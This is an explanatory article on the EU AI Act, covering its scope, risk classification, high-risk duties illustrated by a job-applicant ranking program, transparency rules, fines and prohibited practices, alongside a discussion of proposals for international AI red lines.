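# The EU AI Act as a Model for AI Regulation, and Proposals for International Red Lines

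## What are the AI Act and AI red lines?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its formal name is Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, and it has been in force since 1 August 2024. It bans a short list of AI practices, sets requirements for other uses according to their risk, and has separate rules for the most capable AI models. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI anywhere. (The Commission is the EU's executive, and it proposes EU laws.)

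An AI red line is a limit on the development, behaviour or use of AI that allows no exceptions. Some scientists, campaigners and former political leaders want governments to agree on such limits internationally. The AI Act often comes up in that debate because it contains the best-known legal bans on uses of AI. Those bans apply only within the EU's jurisdiction, but an international red line would have to bind everyone.

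### Whom the Act binds

An EU directive requires each member state to write its own law to carry it out. According to *European Union regulations*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, a regulation applies in the member states without such a law, binds in its entirety, and can create rights and duties that people may invoke before national courts. It also applies directly to private companies. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026), a comparison of international instruments on AI, treats this as unique to the EU, since international agreements ordinarily bind governments.

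Article 2 sets out the Act's scope. A company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market must comply wherever it is based, so a developer in California with customers in Spain has the same duties as a developer in Paris. The Act also covers organisations in the EU that use AI systems. The widest clause covers companies in other countries whenever someone uses their system's output in the EU. For example, a bank in Frankfurt might send loan applications to a contractor in India, whose software scores them. The Act applies to the contractor because the bank uses the scores in the EU, even if the contractor has sold no software there.

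The AI Act's scope depends on location. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* describes the Act as covering results "on EU citizens", which is slightly inaccurate because a Brazilian living in Lisbon has the same protection as a Portuguese neighbour.

Most duties under the AI Act fall on either providers or deployers, both defined in Article 3. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. If a software firm sells a program that ranks job applicants, the firm is the provider and the employer who uses the program is the deployer. The applicants are neither, and nor is someone who uses a chatbot at home to write a wedding speech. An employer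 that built and used its own ranking program would be both provider and deployer.

The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or AI developed solely for scientific research. It also excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Free and open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's bans or transparency rules.

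### What counts as an AI system

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that is designed to work with some degree of autonomy and that infers from its input how to produce outputs. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to affect a physical or virtual environment. A system can meet the definition whether or not it continues to learn after release.

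Whether software meets this definition depends mostly on whether it "infers". *Recital 12*, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, contrasts inference with software that only executes rules written by people. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) give examples of software that does and does not qualify. A spam filter is an AI system because it learns from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam. The software that does not qualify includes ordinary spreadsheets, a database that finds every customer who bought a product last month, and a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature by averaging last week's.

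The border is less clear than these examples suggest. The guidelines count early medical expert systems as AI because those systems reason from knowledge that doctors have encoded. They exclude a classical chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by a formula, although that formula also encodes human knowledge. They also exclude some systems that use machine learning, because a basic statistical rule could perform as well. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such cases authoritatively.

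The Commission expects that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act, even if they meet the Act's definition of an AI system, because the duties apply to particular uses.

The Act treats models separately from systems. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other developers can build it into many products. The language model behind a chatbot is a general-purpose AI model, and the chatbot itself is a system. The original proposal did not make this distinction, and adding it took up much of the negotiation.

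### From proposal to law

Arguments about red lines began before the Act was drafted. In 2018 the Commission appointed an expert group to advise it on AI. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) recount in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that members soon described pressure from industry, which led the group to drop the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from its recommendations. The Commission's proposal of 21 April 2021 still contained four prohibitions: two on manipulation, one on social scoring by public authorities, and one on live facial recognition and similar techniques, with exceptions for the police.

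The rest of the proposal regulated AI by what people use it for. It would impose strict duties on software for screening job applicants but none on a spam filter. This approach works well enough when a system has one purpose, but a model that can screen applicants, write code and answer medical questions is hard to classify by use.

EU legislators were already working on rules for general-purpose AI when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised legislators. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, disputes the common account that it forced them to start again. Uuk's employer, the Future of Life Institute, pointed out the gap in the draft Act's coverage of general-purpose AI in a public consultation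 in August 2021. Slovenia raised it that November while chairing the Council, the body in which national governments negotiate EU laws, and France advanced a proposal in 2022. Uuk helped to shape the provisions on general-purpose AI and so has an interest in this account, but the dates support it. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, the Council agreed its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, and that text already contained provisions on general-purpose AI. ChatGPT seems to have changed the politics of the Act more than the understanding of what it needed to cover.

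In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position with tiered rules for general-purpose AI models. France, Germany and Italy then pressed for codes of conduct instead, Agence Europe reported, and the issue was among the most contested in the final talks between Parliament, Council and Commission. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December 2023, after a session that lasted 36 hours, according to Gstrein and colleagues. The deal largely followed Parliament's approach, giving every provider of a general-purpose model some duties and the providers of the most capable models more.

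The EU formally adopted the Act in 2024. Parliament approved the text in March by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, and the Council approved it in May. The EU has amended the Act once since then, in July 2026. The law firm Cooley describes the changes as targeted and says they leave the Act's overall structure intact.

### A product-safety law with rights added

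The drafters of the AI Act took its form from EU product-safety law. Much of it therefore concerns conformity assessments, technical standards and market surveillance, which may seem odd to readers who expect a charter of digital rights. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius traced much of the draft's wording to a 2008 EU decision that serves as a template for rules on marketing products.

Under that template, the law sets requirements for a product, usually in general terms, and standards bodies fill in the technical detail. Before sale, the manufacturer must check that the product meets the requirements, a step called a conformity assessment. For some products, an outside body has to do the check. The manufacturer then puts the CE marking on the product, as seen on toys and electrical goods in Europe. National market surveillance authorities check products on sale and can have unsafe ones withdrawn.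 The AI Act applies this sequence to high-risk AI systems, with the provider in the role of the manufacturer.

This form suits the Act's main legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that goods and services can move freely between member states. These common rules can displace national ones. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius worried that the draft would stop member states from pursuing legitimate AI policies. The final Act makes a specific exception that lets member states keep or adopt laws that protect workers better when employers use AI.

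The AI Act was always concerned with more than safety in the ordinary sense. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, may discriminate without injuring anybody. Gstrein and colleagues describe the final Act as a hybrid in which most provisions still deal with product safety, standards and consumer protection, while others, especially the bans, cover non-discrimination, data protection and even criminal procedure. Civil society groups and some academics had criticised the product-safety approach, and during 2023 Parliament pushed for more weight on the fundamental rights that the EU's Charter guarantees. Its negotiating position required an assessment of the effects on those rights in certain cases.

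Lawyers disagree about how well the two parts fit together. According to a post on the IACL-AIDC Blog, *The EU AI Act*, product rules fix in advance what a manufacturer must do, and they have so far relied on things that are easy to measure. Courts decide what rights such as privacy or non-discrimination require afterwards, based on the facts and arguments of each case. An engineer can test a toy against a number, but it is much less clear what number would show that a hiring program is fair. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, warn that the combination can fail if it does not account for such structural differences. These arguments are based on the law's design, and there is little experience to test them against because most of the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

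### What a red line is

*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post by campaigners on the OECD's AI policy site, defines red lines as "specific, non-negotiable prohibitions" on AI uses and behaviours too dangerous or unethical to permit. In practice, people use the term more loosely. The same post, for example, counts the AI Act's ban on live biometric identification as a red line, although the ban has exceptions for law enforcement. Discussions of red lines also often blur three more important distinctions.

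A prohibition can apply to a use of AI, to the behaviour of a system, or to the development of a kind of system. In the case of biological weapons, a ban on use would forbid people to seek an AI system's help in making one. A ban on behaviour would require the system to refuse, even when a user asks in a clever way, and the developer would have to show before release that it does. A ban on development would forbid anyone to build a model with the relevant knowledge and skill. The OECD post recognises the first two categories but does not treat the third separately. It should, because a laboratory could train a dangerous model and keep it in-house without breaking any rule on use. Proposals to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, are bans on development.

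The AI Act's bans apply to selling a system, putting it into service or using it. They do not cover development because the Act is a form of product-safety law, which applies once a product reaches the market. The 2026 amendment made this explicit when it added a ban on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. A recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) states that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. The ban also goes some way towards regulating how systems behave, since it covers any system that foreseeably and reproducibly generates such images and lacks adequate safeguards, as well as systems made for that purpose.

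The AI Act also differs from an international agreement in whom it binds. Although 27 states made the Act together, it works like a domestic law for everyone else. It binds those who do business in the EU or whose systems produce output used there, but it doesn't commit any other government. An international agreement binds the states that join it. Those states then usually need their own laws to bind companies, so a global red line would probably still depend on national or EU legislation to reach developers.

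Finally, governments can agree on something without being legally bound by it. A treaty creates obligations under international law for the states that ratify it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a treaty on AI, the Framework Convention, in May 2024. A political declaration records what governments intend, and a government that ignores it may damage its reputation but breaks no law. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement of this kind, undertaking to identify risk thresholds for the most capable models. Headlines tend to call both "agreements", and proposals can be ambiguous in the same way. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a 2025 appeal, asked governments for an international "political agreement", which could mean something well short of a treaty.

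The Act's bans, including its ban on social scoring, apply only to activity connected to the EU. A company may not sell a prohibited scoring system in the EU, and a foreign company may not supply prohibited scores for use there. If the same foreign company scores the residents of another country for that country's government, and nobody uses the results in the EU, the Act does not apply. To forbid this, the other country would have to pass its own ban or join a treaty that required one.

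## How does the Act sort AI systems by risk, and what does each class require?

The AI Act sorts AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It prohibits a few practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers, only if they meet many requirements. It requires companies to disclose the use of AI in chatbots, image generators and a few other kinds of system. It places almost no requirements on everything else, from spam filters to film recommendations.

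The European Commission draws these classes as a pyramid with four levels, from unacceptable risk at the top to minimal risk at the bottom, but the classes can overlap. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, has to meet both the high-risk requirements and the transparency duties. Article 4 requires all providers and deployers, even those of minimal-risk systems, to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the 2026 amendment weakened this duty, they had to do their best to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

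The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, with duties that depend on the model and especially on how capable it is. A company that builds a product on such a model still has to classify the product. The same language model might therefore be used in a holiday planner, which has hardly any duties, and in a recruitment program, which is high-risk.

As amended in 2026, the Act applies its requirements for high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products. These dates come from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a mark-up of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

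### How a system becomes high-risk

A system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its purpose.

The product test covers AI in goods that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate, such as toys, lifts and medical devices. The AI system must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must need a check by an outside body before sale. The Commission gives the example of AI in robot-assisted surgery. A product doesn't count if the law requires an outside check only because the product might interfere with radio signals.

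The 2026 amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component". An AI system now has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems that only make a product more efficient or convenient generally do not qualify. In a lift, for example, software that stops the doors closing on somebody's arm would meet the definition, but software that shortens waiting times by choosing which car to send would not.

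This exclusion doesn't cover AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety. These are still safety components, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rules by describing a dangerous function as a convenience. The two provisions may be hard to apply together. A recital in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) emphasizes the provider's chosen purpose, whereas the rule about failure applies whatever the purpose.

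The Act's requirements for high-risk AI apply only indirectly to some products, such as cars, trains, aircraft and ships, which have their own approval systems. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes technical rules for these sectors. The 2026 amendment added machinery to this group, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary. The maker of an AI safety system for factory robots will therefore deal mainly with machinery law.

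Annex III lists the purposes that make a system high-risk, in eight areas:

| Area | High-risk purposes include |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, sorting them by sensitive traits, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education | Admissions, grading, detecting cheating in tests |
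| Employment | Filtering applications, evaluating candidates, decisions on promotion and dismissal, monitoring performance |
| Essential services | Eligibility for public benefits, credit scoring, pricing of life and health insurance, handling of emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Lie detectors, weighing the reliability of evidence, some assessments of who may offend |
| Migration and borders | Risk assessments of travellers, examination of asylum and visa applications |
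| Justice and democracy | Helping judges to research and apply the law, influencing how people vote |

The entries are often narrower than the area names suggest. Credit scoring is high-risk, but detecting financial fraud is not. Face recognition is high-risk when it picks a person out of a crowd, but not when it checks that a traveller matches their own passport photo.

When the Act classifies a system by its purpose, it uses the purpose that the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. If a firm sells a general text-analysis program and its brochure recommends it for shortlisting job candidates, the program has a high-risk purpose.

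The Commission can add new uses to the list without a new law, but only within the eight areas and only if they are at least as risky as those already listed. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to add a ninth area.

### The exemption for systems that pose no significant risk

Some Annex III systems do very little. Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. It has to meet at least one of four conditions, which are easiest to see in recruitment:

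- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as filing each application under the right vacancy.
- It improves something that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's assessment.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a recruiter who has started to mark more harshly. It must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
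- It prepares material for an assessment, perhaps by translating CVs.

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions for the exemption. In EU data protection law, profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. The rule fits the purpose of the exemption. A profile of a job applicant already contains an assessment of them, so it is hard to argue that it has no influence on the recruiter's decision, whereas a translated CV leaves the recruiter to form their own view. Without the rule, the seller of almost any scoring tool could call it "preparatory" because a person signs off the result.

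Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, and no authority has to approve the decision in advance. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasoning before sale and register the system in an EU database, most of which is public. National authorities may then ask for the reasoning.

### An example: ranking job applicants

Suppose a software firm with a worldwide turnover of €2 billion sells a program that reads CVs, then scores and ranks the applicants. A supermarket chain buys the program to help it hire shop staff. The firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer.

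The program falls under Annex III, whose employment entry covers systems for analysing and filtering job applications and for evaluating candidates. Annex I doesn't apply because the program isn't part of a regulated product such as a lift. The firm might argue that the ranking is only preparatory, since a recruiter at the chain makes the final choice. That argument would fail because scoring applicants is profiling. It would be weak anyway, because if 800 people apply and the recruiter has time to read 50 CVs, the ranking rules out most applicants before the recruiter sees their CVs.

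The program is therefore high-risk, and the firm has to meet the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 before it sells it.

**Risk management.** Throughout the program's life, the firm must look for known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. One risk is that the program marks down people with career gaps, many of whom have been ill or have raised children. The firm must also consider foreseeable misuse, such as the chain rejecting everyone below a certain score without looking at their applications.

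Under the Act, the firm should first remove or reduce these risks through design, then control those it cannot remove, and give the chain the information and any training it needs. The firm must also test the program against measures and thresholds it has set in advance. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not give a figure for acceptable risk. The firm's duty covers only risks it can reasonably reduce through design or by providing technical information.

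The data used for training and testing must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. It must also suit the place and setting in which customers will use the program. Data on American office workers, for example, would be a poor basis for ranking shop assistants in Poland. The firm must check its data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against it. Bias is a serious problem in recruitment software because a program trained on a company's past hiring decisions will tend to repeat the preferences behind them.

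Checking for bias can require sensitive data. The firm can't easily find out whether its program disadvantages an ethnic minority unless it knows which applicants belong to one, and EU data protection law restricts the use of such information. Article 4a makes an exception that lets the firm use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. The firm must protect the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once it has corrected the bias. Before the 2026 amendment, only providers of high-risk systems could rely on this exception. The amendment extended it to deployers and to providers of other AI systems and models, so the supermarket chain could now run such a check itself, though it has no duty to.

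**Documentation and logs.** The firm must write technical documentation that describes the program's purpose, design, training data and test results in enough detail for an authority to judge whether the program complies. It must keep this documentation for ten years after the program goes on sale. Smaller companies may use a simplified form. The program must also record events automatically so that people can later trace how it worked and spot problems.

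**Instructions and human oversight.** The firm must tell the chain how accurate the program is, what could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. It must also design the program so that people can oversee it effectively. The recruiter should be able to interpret a score, overrule it and, if necessary, stop the program. The Act mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. But Article 14 doesn't require a person to make each decision from scratch, and a recruiter who can overrule the program might seldom do so. The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, where two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

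**Accuracy and security.** The program must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the firm must state that level in the instructions. The program must also withstand manipulation, such as applicants hiding text in their CVs that a person cannot see but that raises their score. If the program keeps learning from the chain's hires, the firm must guard against feedback loops, because the program's earlier rankings will have influenced who was hired.

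Words such as "appropriate" and "acceptable" leave the requirements open to interpretation. Harmonised standards should supply the technical detail, but they are late, which was one reason for postponing the requirements. A provider that follows the standards will be presumed to comply with the requirements they cover.

### Who checks the program

For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including employment, the provider carries out its own conformity assessment, with no outside body involved. It verifies that its quality management system, the written procedures by which it designs, tests and monitors its products, meets the Act's requirements. It then examines the technical documentation to see whether the AI system complies, and checks that it developed the AI system as the documentation describes.

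As an exception, providers of biometric systems may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where these are not available, specifications that the Commission has adopted in their place. Otherwise a notified body, an independent organisation authorised by a member state, must carry out the assessment. High-risk AI in products follows the procedure in the product's own safety law, which often involves a notified body too.

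Once the assessment is complete, the firm signs a declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the program's compliance. It puts the CE marking on the program, in digital form if necessary, and registers itself and the program in the EU database. If the firm had no office in the EU, it would also have to appoint a representative there. Substantially modifying the program later would require a new assessment.

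The CE marking on most Annex III systems will therefore show only that the provider believes its system complies. Authorities can check this afterwards. The text in Osborne Clarke's mark-up gives them access to the provider's documentation and data sets, and to its source code if they need it to judge compliance and other methods have failed or been exhausted. How effective this oversight is will depend on how often authorities carry out checks. The Commission can also require outside checks for the other seven areas, but must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

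### What the employer must do

The supermarket chain has lighter duties. It must follow the firm's instructions and put trained people with enough authority in charge of oversight. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data is relevant and representative enough for the program's purpose. It must also monitor the program and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the program poses a risk even when used as instructed, the chain must stop using it and inform the firm and the authorities.

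The chain must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk AI system to help make decisions about them. Before using the program on its existing staff, perhaps to decide on promotions, it must inform them and their representatives.

An employer can take on a provider's duties without meaning to. Under Article 25, this happens to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the chain set up a general-purpose chatbot to score CVs instead of buying the ranking program, it would probably count as the provider of a high-risk system and have to meet all the requirements. The chatbot's developer would have to provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. This rule could surprise many employers,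 because anyone can easily paste a CV into a chatbot.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must assess how a high-risk system may affect people's rights before they first use it. This duty, set out in Article 27, applies to public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The supermarket chain does not have to carry out an assessment, but a city council that bought the same ranking program would have to.

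The council would have to describe how it will use the program, for how long and how often. It would also have to identify the groups of people the program is likely to affect and the specific harms they might suffer. It would set out its arrangements for human oversight and what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. It would have to send the results to the market surveillance authority and include a summary when it registers its use of the program in the EU database.

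Deployers will have to use an official template for this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission published a draft in November 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. The AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights. If a council has already done a data protection impact assessment, the 2026 amendment lets it reuse the relevant parts.

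It is odd that this duty requires a council, but not a supermarket, to think through the consequences of using a hiring program in advance, since an applicant whom a biased program rejects loses the same job opportunity either way. For the supermarket, the Act relies on the provider to anticipate, as part of its risk management, how all sorts of customers will use the program.

### Monitoring and serious incidents

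After the sale, the software firm, as the provider, must collect and analyse data on how its program performs in use, following a written plan. If it has reason to believe that the program no longer complies with the Act, it must immediately correct the fault or take the program out of use.

The firm also has to report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. The definition covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The last category matters most for recruitment. If the firm learned that its program was unlawfully marking down older applicants, it would probably have to report it, even if nobody was physically injured.

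The firm must report an incident as soon as it establishes that its program caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It must normally do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or for a "widespread infringement", which broadly means a breach that harms people in several member states. A discriminatory ranking program sold across the EU could well count as a widespread infringement.

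### Transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and generated content

Article 50 deals with the separate problem of people not realising that they are talking to a machine or looking at something a machine made. Its duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers whose content generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output.

Providers have two of the duties. A chatbot's provider must design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. A provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect. The marking must be as reliable as is technically feasible, taking cost into account. Tools that only help with standard editing, or that do not substantially change the user's input, are exempt from the marking duty.

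Viewers may not be able to see a mark meant for software, so deployers have duties too. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that the content is artificial. The definition covers images, audio and video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would wrongly seem authentic, so a convincing picture of a real bridge collapsing would count. Deployers of obviously artistic or satirical works need only disclose the artificial content in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

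The disclosure rules are less strict for text. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform people about matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article about an election without a label if an editor has checked it. The newspaper would still have to label a deepfake that accompanied the article, because the exception for editorial review covers only text.

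Companies that use systems to recognise emotions or to categorise people by biometric data must also inform the people exposed to them. All of these duties have exceptions for criminal investigations, and the duties on deployers do not apply to purely personal uses. For example, someone who makes a deepfake of a friend for a birthday party does not have to label it under Article 50, but the provider of the software must still mark the file.

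### Fines

The Act sets three levels of maximum fines. For most companies, each maximum is a fixed sum or a percentage of the previous year's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The last column shows the maximum for the software firm with a turnover of €2 billion.

| Infringement | Maximum fine | Maximum for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | €35 million or 7% of turnover | €140 million |
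| Most duties for high-risk systems, and the transparency duties | €15 million or 3% of turnover | €60 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities or notified bodies | €7.5 million or 1% of turnover | €20 million |

If the firm sold its ranking program without examining the training data for bias, it could therefore be fined up to €60 million. The percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million for the two higher levels of fine, and €750 million for the lowest.

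For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is instead the lower of the two amounts. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000 for breaching the high-risk requirements and €700,000 for a prohibited practice.

The 2026 amendment added a group of slightly larger companies, called small mid-caps. According to Orrick, these have fewer than 750 employees and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. Their fines are also capped at the lower amount, except for prohibited practices. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million would face a fine of at most €3 million for breaching the high-risk requirements but up to €35 million for a prohibited practice.

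National authorities or courts impose most of these fines, but the AI Office imposes them for many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. Whoever sets the amount must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate, the company's size and cooperation, and any fine it has already received for the same conduct. Each member state decides whether, and how far, its public bodies can be fined. The Act's list of duties that carry the 3% maximum does not include the fundamental rights impact assessment, so the penalty for a council that skips one will depend mainly on national law.

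## What does the Act prohibit outright?

Article 5 of the Act bans ten practices. The provider of a high-risk system may sell it once it meets the Act's requirements, but there is generally no such way to make a banned practice legal. A company that engages in one faces the highest level of fines. Eight of the bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The 2026 amendment added the other two, on systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. These two have applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

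Most of the bans are narrower than their names suggest, because a practice is illegal only if it meets several conditions at once. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain these conditions in about 135 pages, with many examples. The Commission published the guidelines two days after the first bans took effect. They are not binding, and the Court of Justice could read Article 5 differently. The Commission wants the bans read narrowly, partly because breaches carry high fines.

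### Manipulation and exploitation of vulnerable people

The first ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must be meant to distort people's behaviour, or actually distort it, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead somebody to make a decision that they would not otherwise have made, and that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

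The ban can apply even if nobody intends the harm. The European Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot that encourages some users to exercise excessively without resting or drinking water. This chatbot is banned if a user could foreseeably have a heart attack as a result and the provider has not taken suitable precautions. The ban does not apply to a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, since any discomfort is temporary and their health improves.

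The Act does not define significant harm. The Commission counts physical, psychological and financial harm, and considers how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises would not normally count as significant harm. A chatbot that merely gets facts wrong usually falls outside the ban, especially if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

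The second ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It applies when an AI system exploits that vulnerability and distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is likely to. An authority does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because children and other vulnerable people may have little such ability to begin with.

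An advertiser could break this rule by using AI to push predatory loans to desperate people in poor postcodes. Choosing customers by the make of their phone or how often they travel would not break it, even though both are related to income. Loneliness does not count as a social situation, because anyone can be lonely, so an authority would have to rely on the first ban to act against a companion app that preyed on lonely adults.

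### Social scoring and crime prediction

Social scoring, the third practice, means evaluating or classifying people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The Act bans it if the score leads to worse treatment that is unjustified, out of proportion to what the person did, or in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The 2021 proposal covered only public authorities, but the final Act also covers companies.

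The European Commission treats it as prohibited social scoring when a town scores its residents' trustworthiness and withdraws benefits from people who return library books late, put their rubbish out on the wrong day or do too little volunteering. By contrast, an insurer may use data from a device in a customer's car to charge more for speeding, if the increase is proportionate, because speeding affects the risk of an accident. The AI system's score need not be the only reason for the bad treatment, but it must play a sufficiently important part. An organisation can also break the ban by using a score it bought from somebody else.

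The fourth ban prohibits using AI to predict whether a person will commit a criminal offence based solely on profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. A police force may not use AI to pick out likely terrorists by their age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. It may use AI to forecast which districts will have the most burglaries, since this does not assess any individual. If the force then used a district's score to judge its residents, it would be assessing individuals and could break the ban.

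The scope of the ban depends on the word "solely". The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The European Commission adds that any other factor must be "real, substantial and meaningful", so police cannot escape the ban by adding a token fact. But the Commission accepts a tool that helps a judge decide whether to detain an accused person before trial, even though its training data includes income, employment and social behaviour. The tool uses much the same kind of information as a banned one. It differs because the accused person already faces a charge, for which there should be evidence, and because the judge makes the decision.

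### Faces, emotions and sensitive traits

The next three bans concern biometric data, meaning data about people's bodies or behaviour, such as their faces and voices.

The Act bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping, the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. Clearview AI, an American company, built its facial search engine from pictures on the internet and sells it to police forces. The ban doesn't cover a developer who collects photographs to train a program that generates pictures of imaginary people, because the developer isn't building a facial recognition database. Data protection law may still apply.

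The Act also bans employers and educational institutions from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may not monitor whether its staff sound cheerful, even if the software provider has left such use out of its terms. It may analyse customers' voices for emotion, because the ban protects only workers and students, but the Act classes this use as high-risk. A haulage firm may use a system that detects when drivers are tired, since the Act treats fatigue as a physical state, not an emotion. The recitals justify the ban on the grounds that these systems may be unreliable across cultures and situations, and that workers and students have little power to object.

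The last of the three forbids AI systems that use individuals' biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. It would be illegal to sell a program that claims to tell from a photograph whether somebody is gay. A developer may still label a lawfully acquired set of photographs by skin colour, for instance to check that a system recognises everyone equally well. The ban covers only these traits, not others such as age or eye colour.

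### Live facial recognition by the police

The eighth ban is on real-time remote biometric identification. In practice this mostly means live facial recognition, in which software compares the face of everyone who passes a camera with a list of wanted people. Police may not use it in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- To search for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people.
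- To prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack.
- To locate or identify someone suspected of a serious crime. The crime must be on a list in Annex II, which includes murder, rape, armed robbery, drug trafficking and environmental crime. It must also carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

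Police could not, therefore, scan the crowd outside a football ground for shoplifters.

Police may use the technology only if their member state passes a law allowing it. Each state chooses which of the purposes and crimes listed in the Act its law will cover. The law must include detailed rules on requests, permissions and supervision, and it may be stricter than the Act.

Suppose a man has abducted a child, and the police expect him to take her through a railway station. If national law allows them to search for him there with live facial recognition, they must first assess how the search would affect fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They must then ask a court or an independent authority with binding powers for permission. They must show that the search is necessary and proportionate, and limit how long it lasts, where it takes place and whom it targets. In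 an emergency they may start at once, but they must ask for permission within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results.

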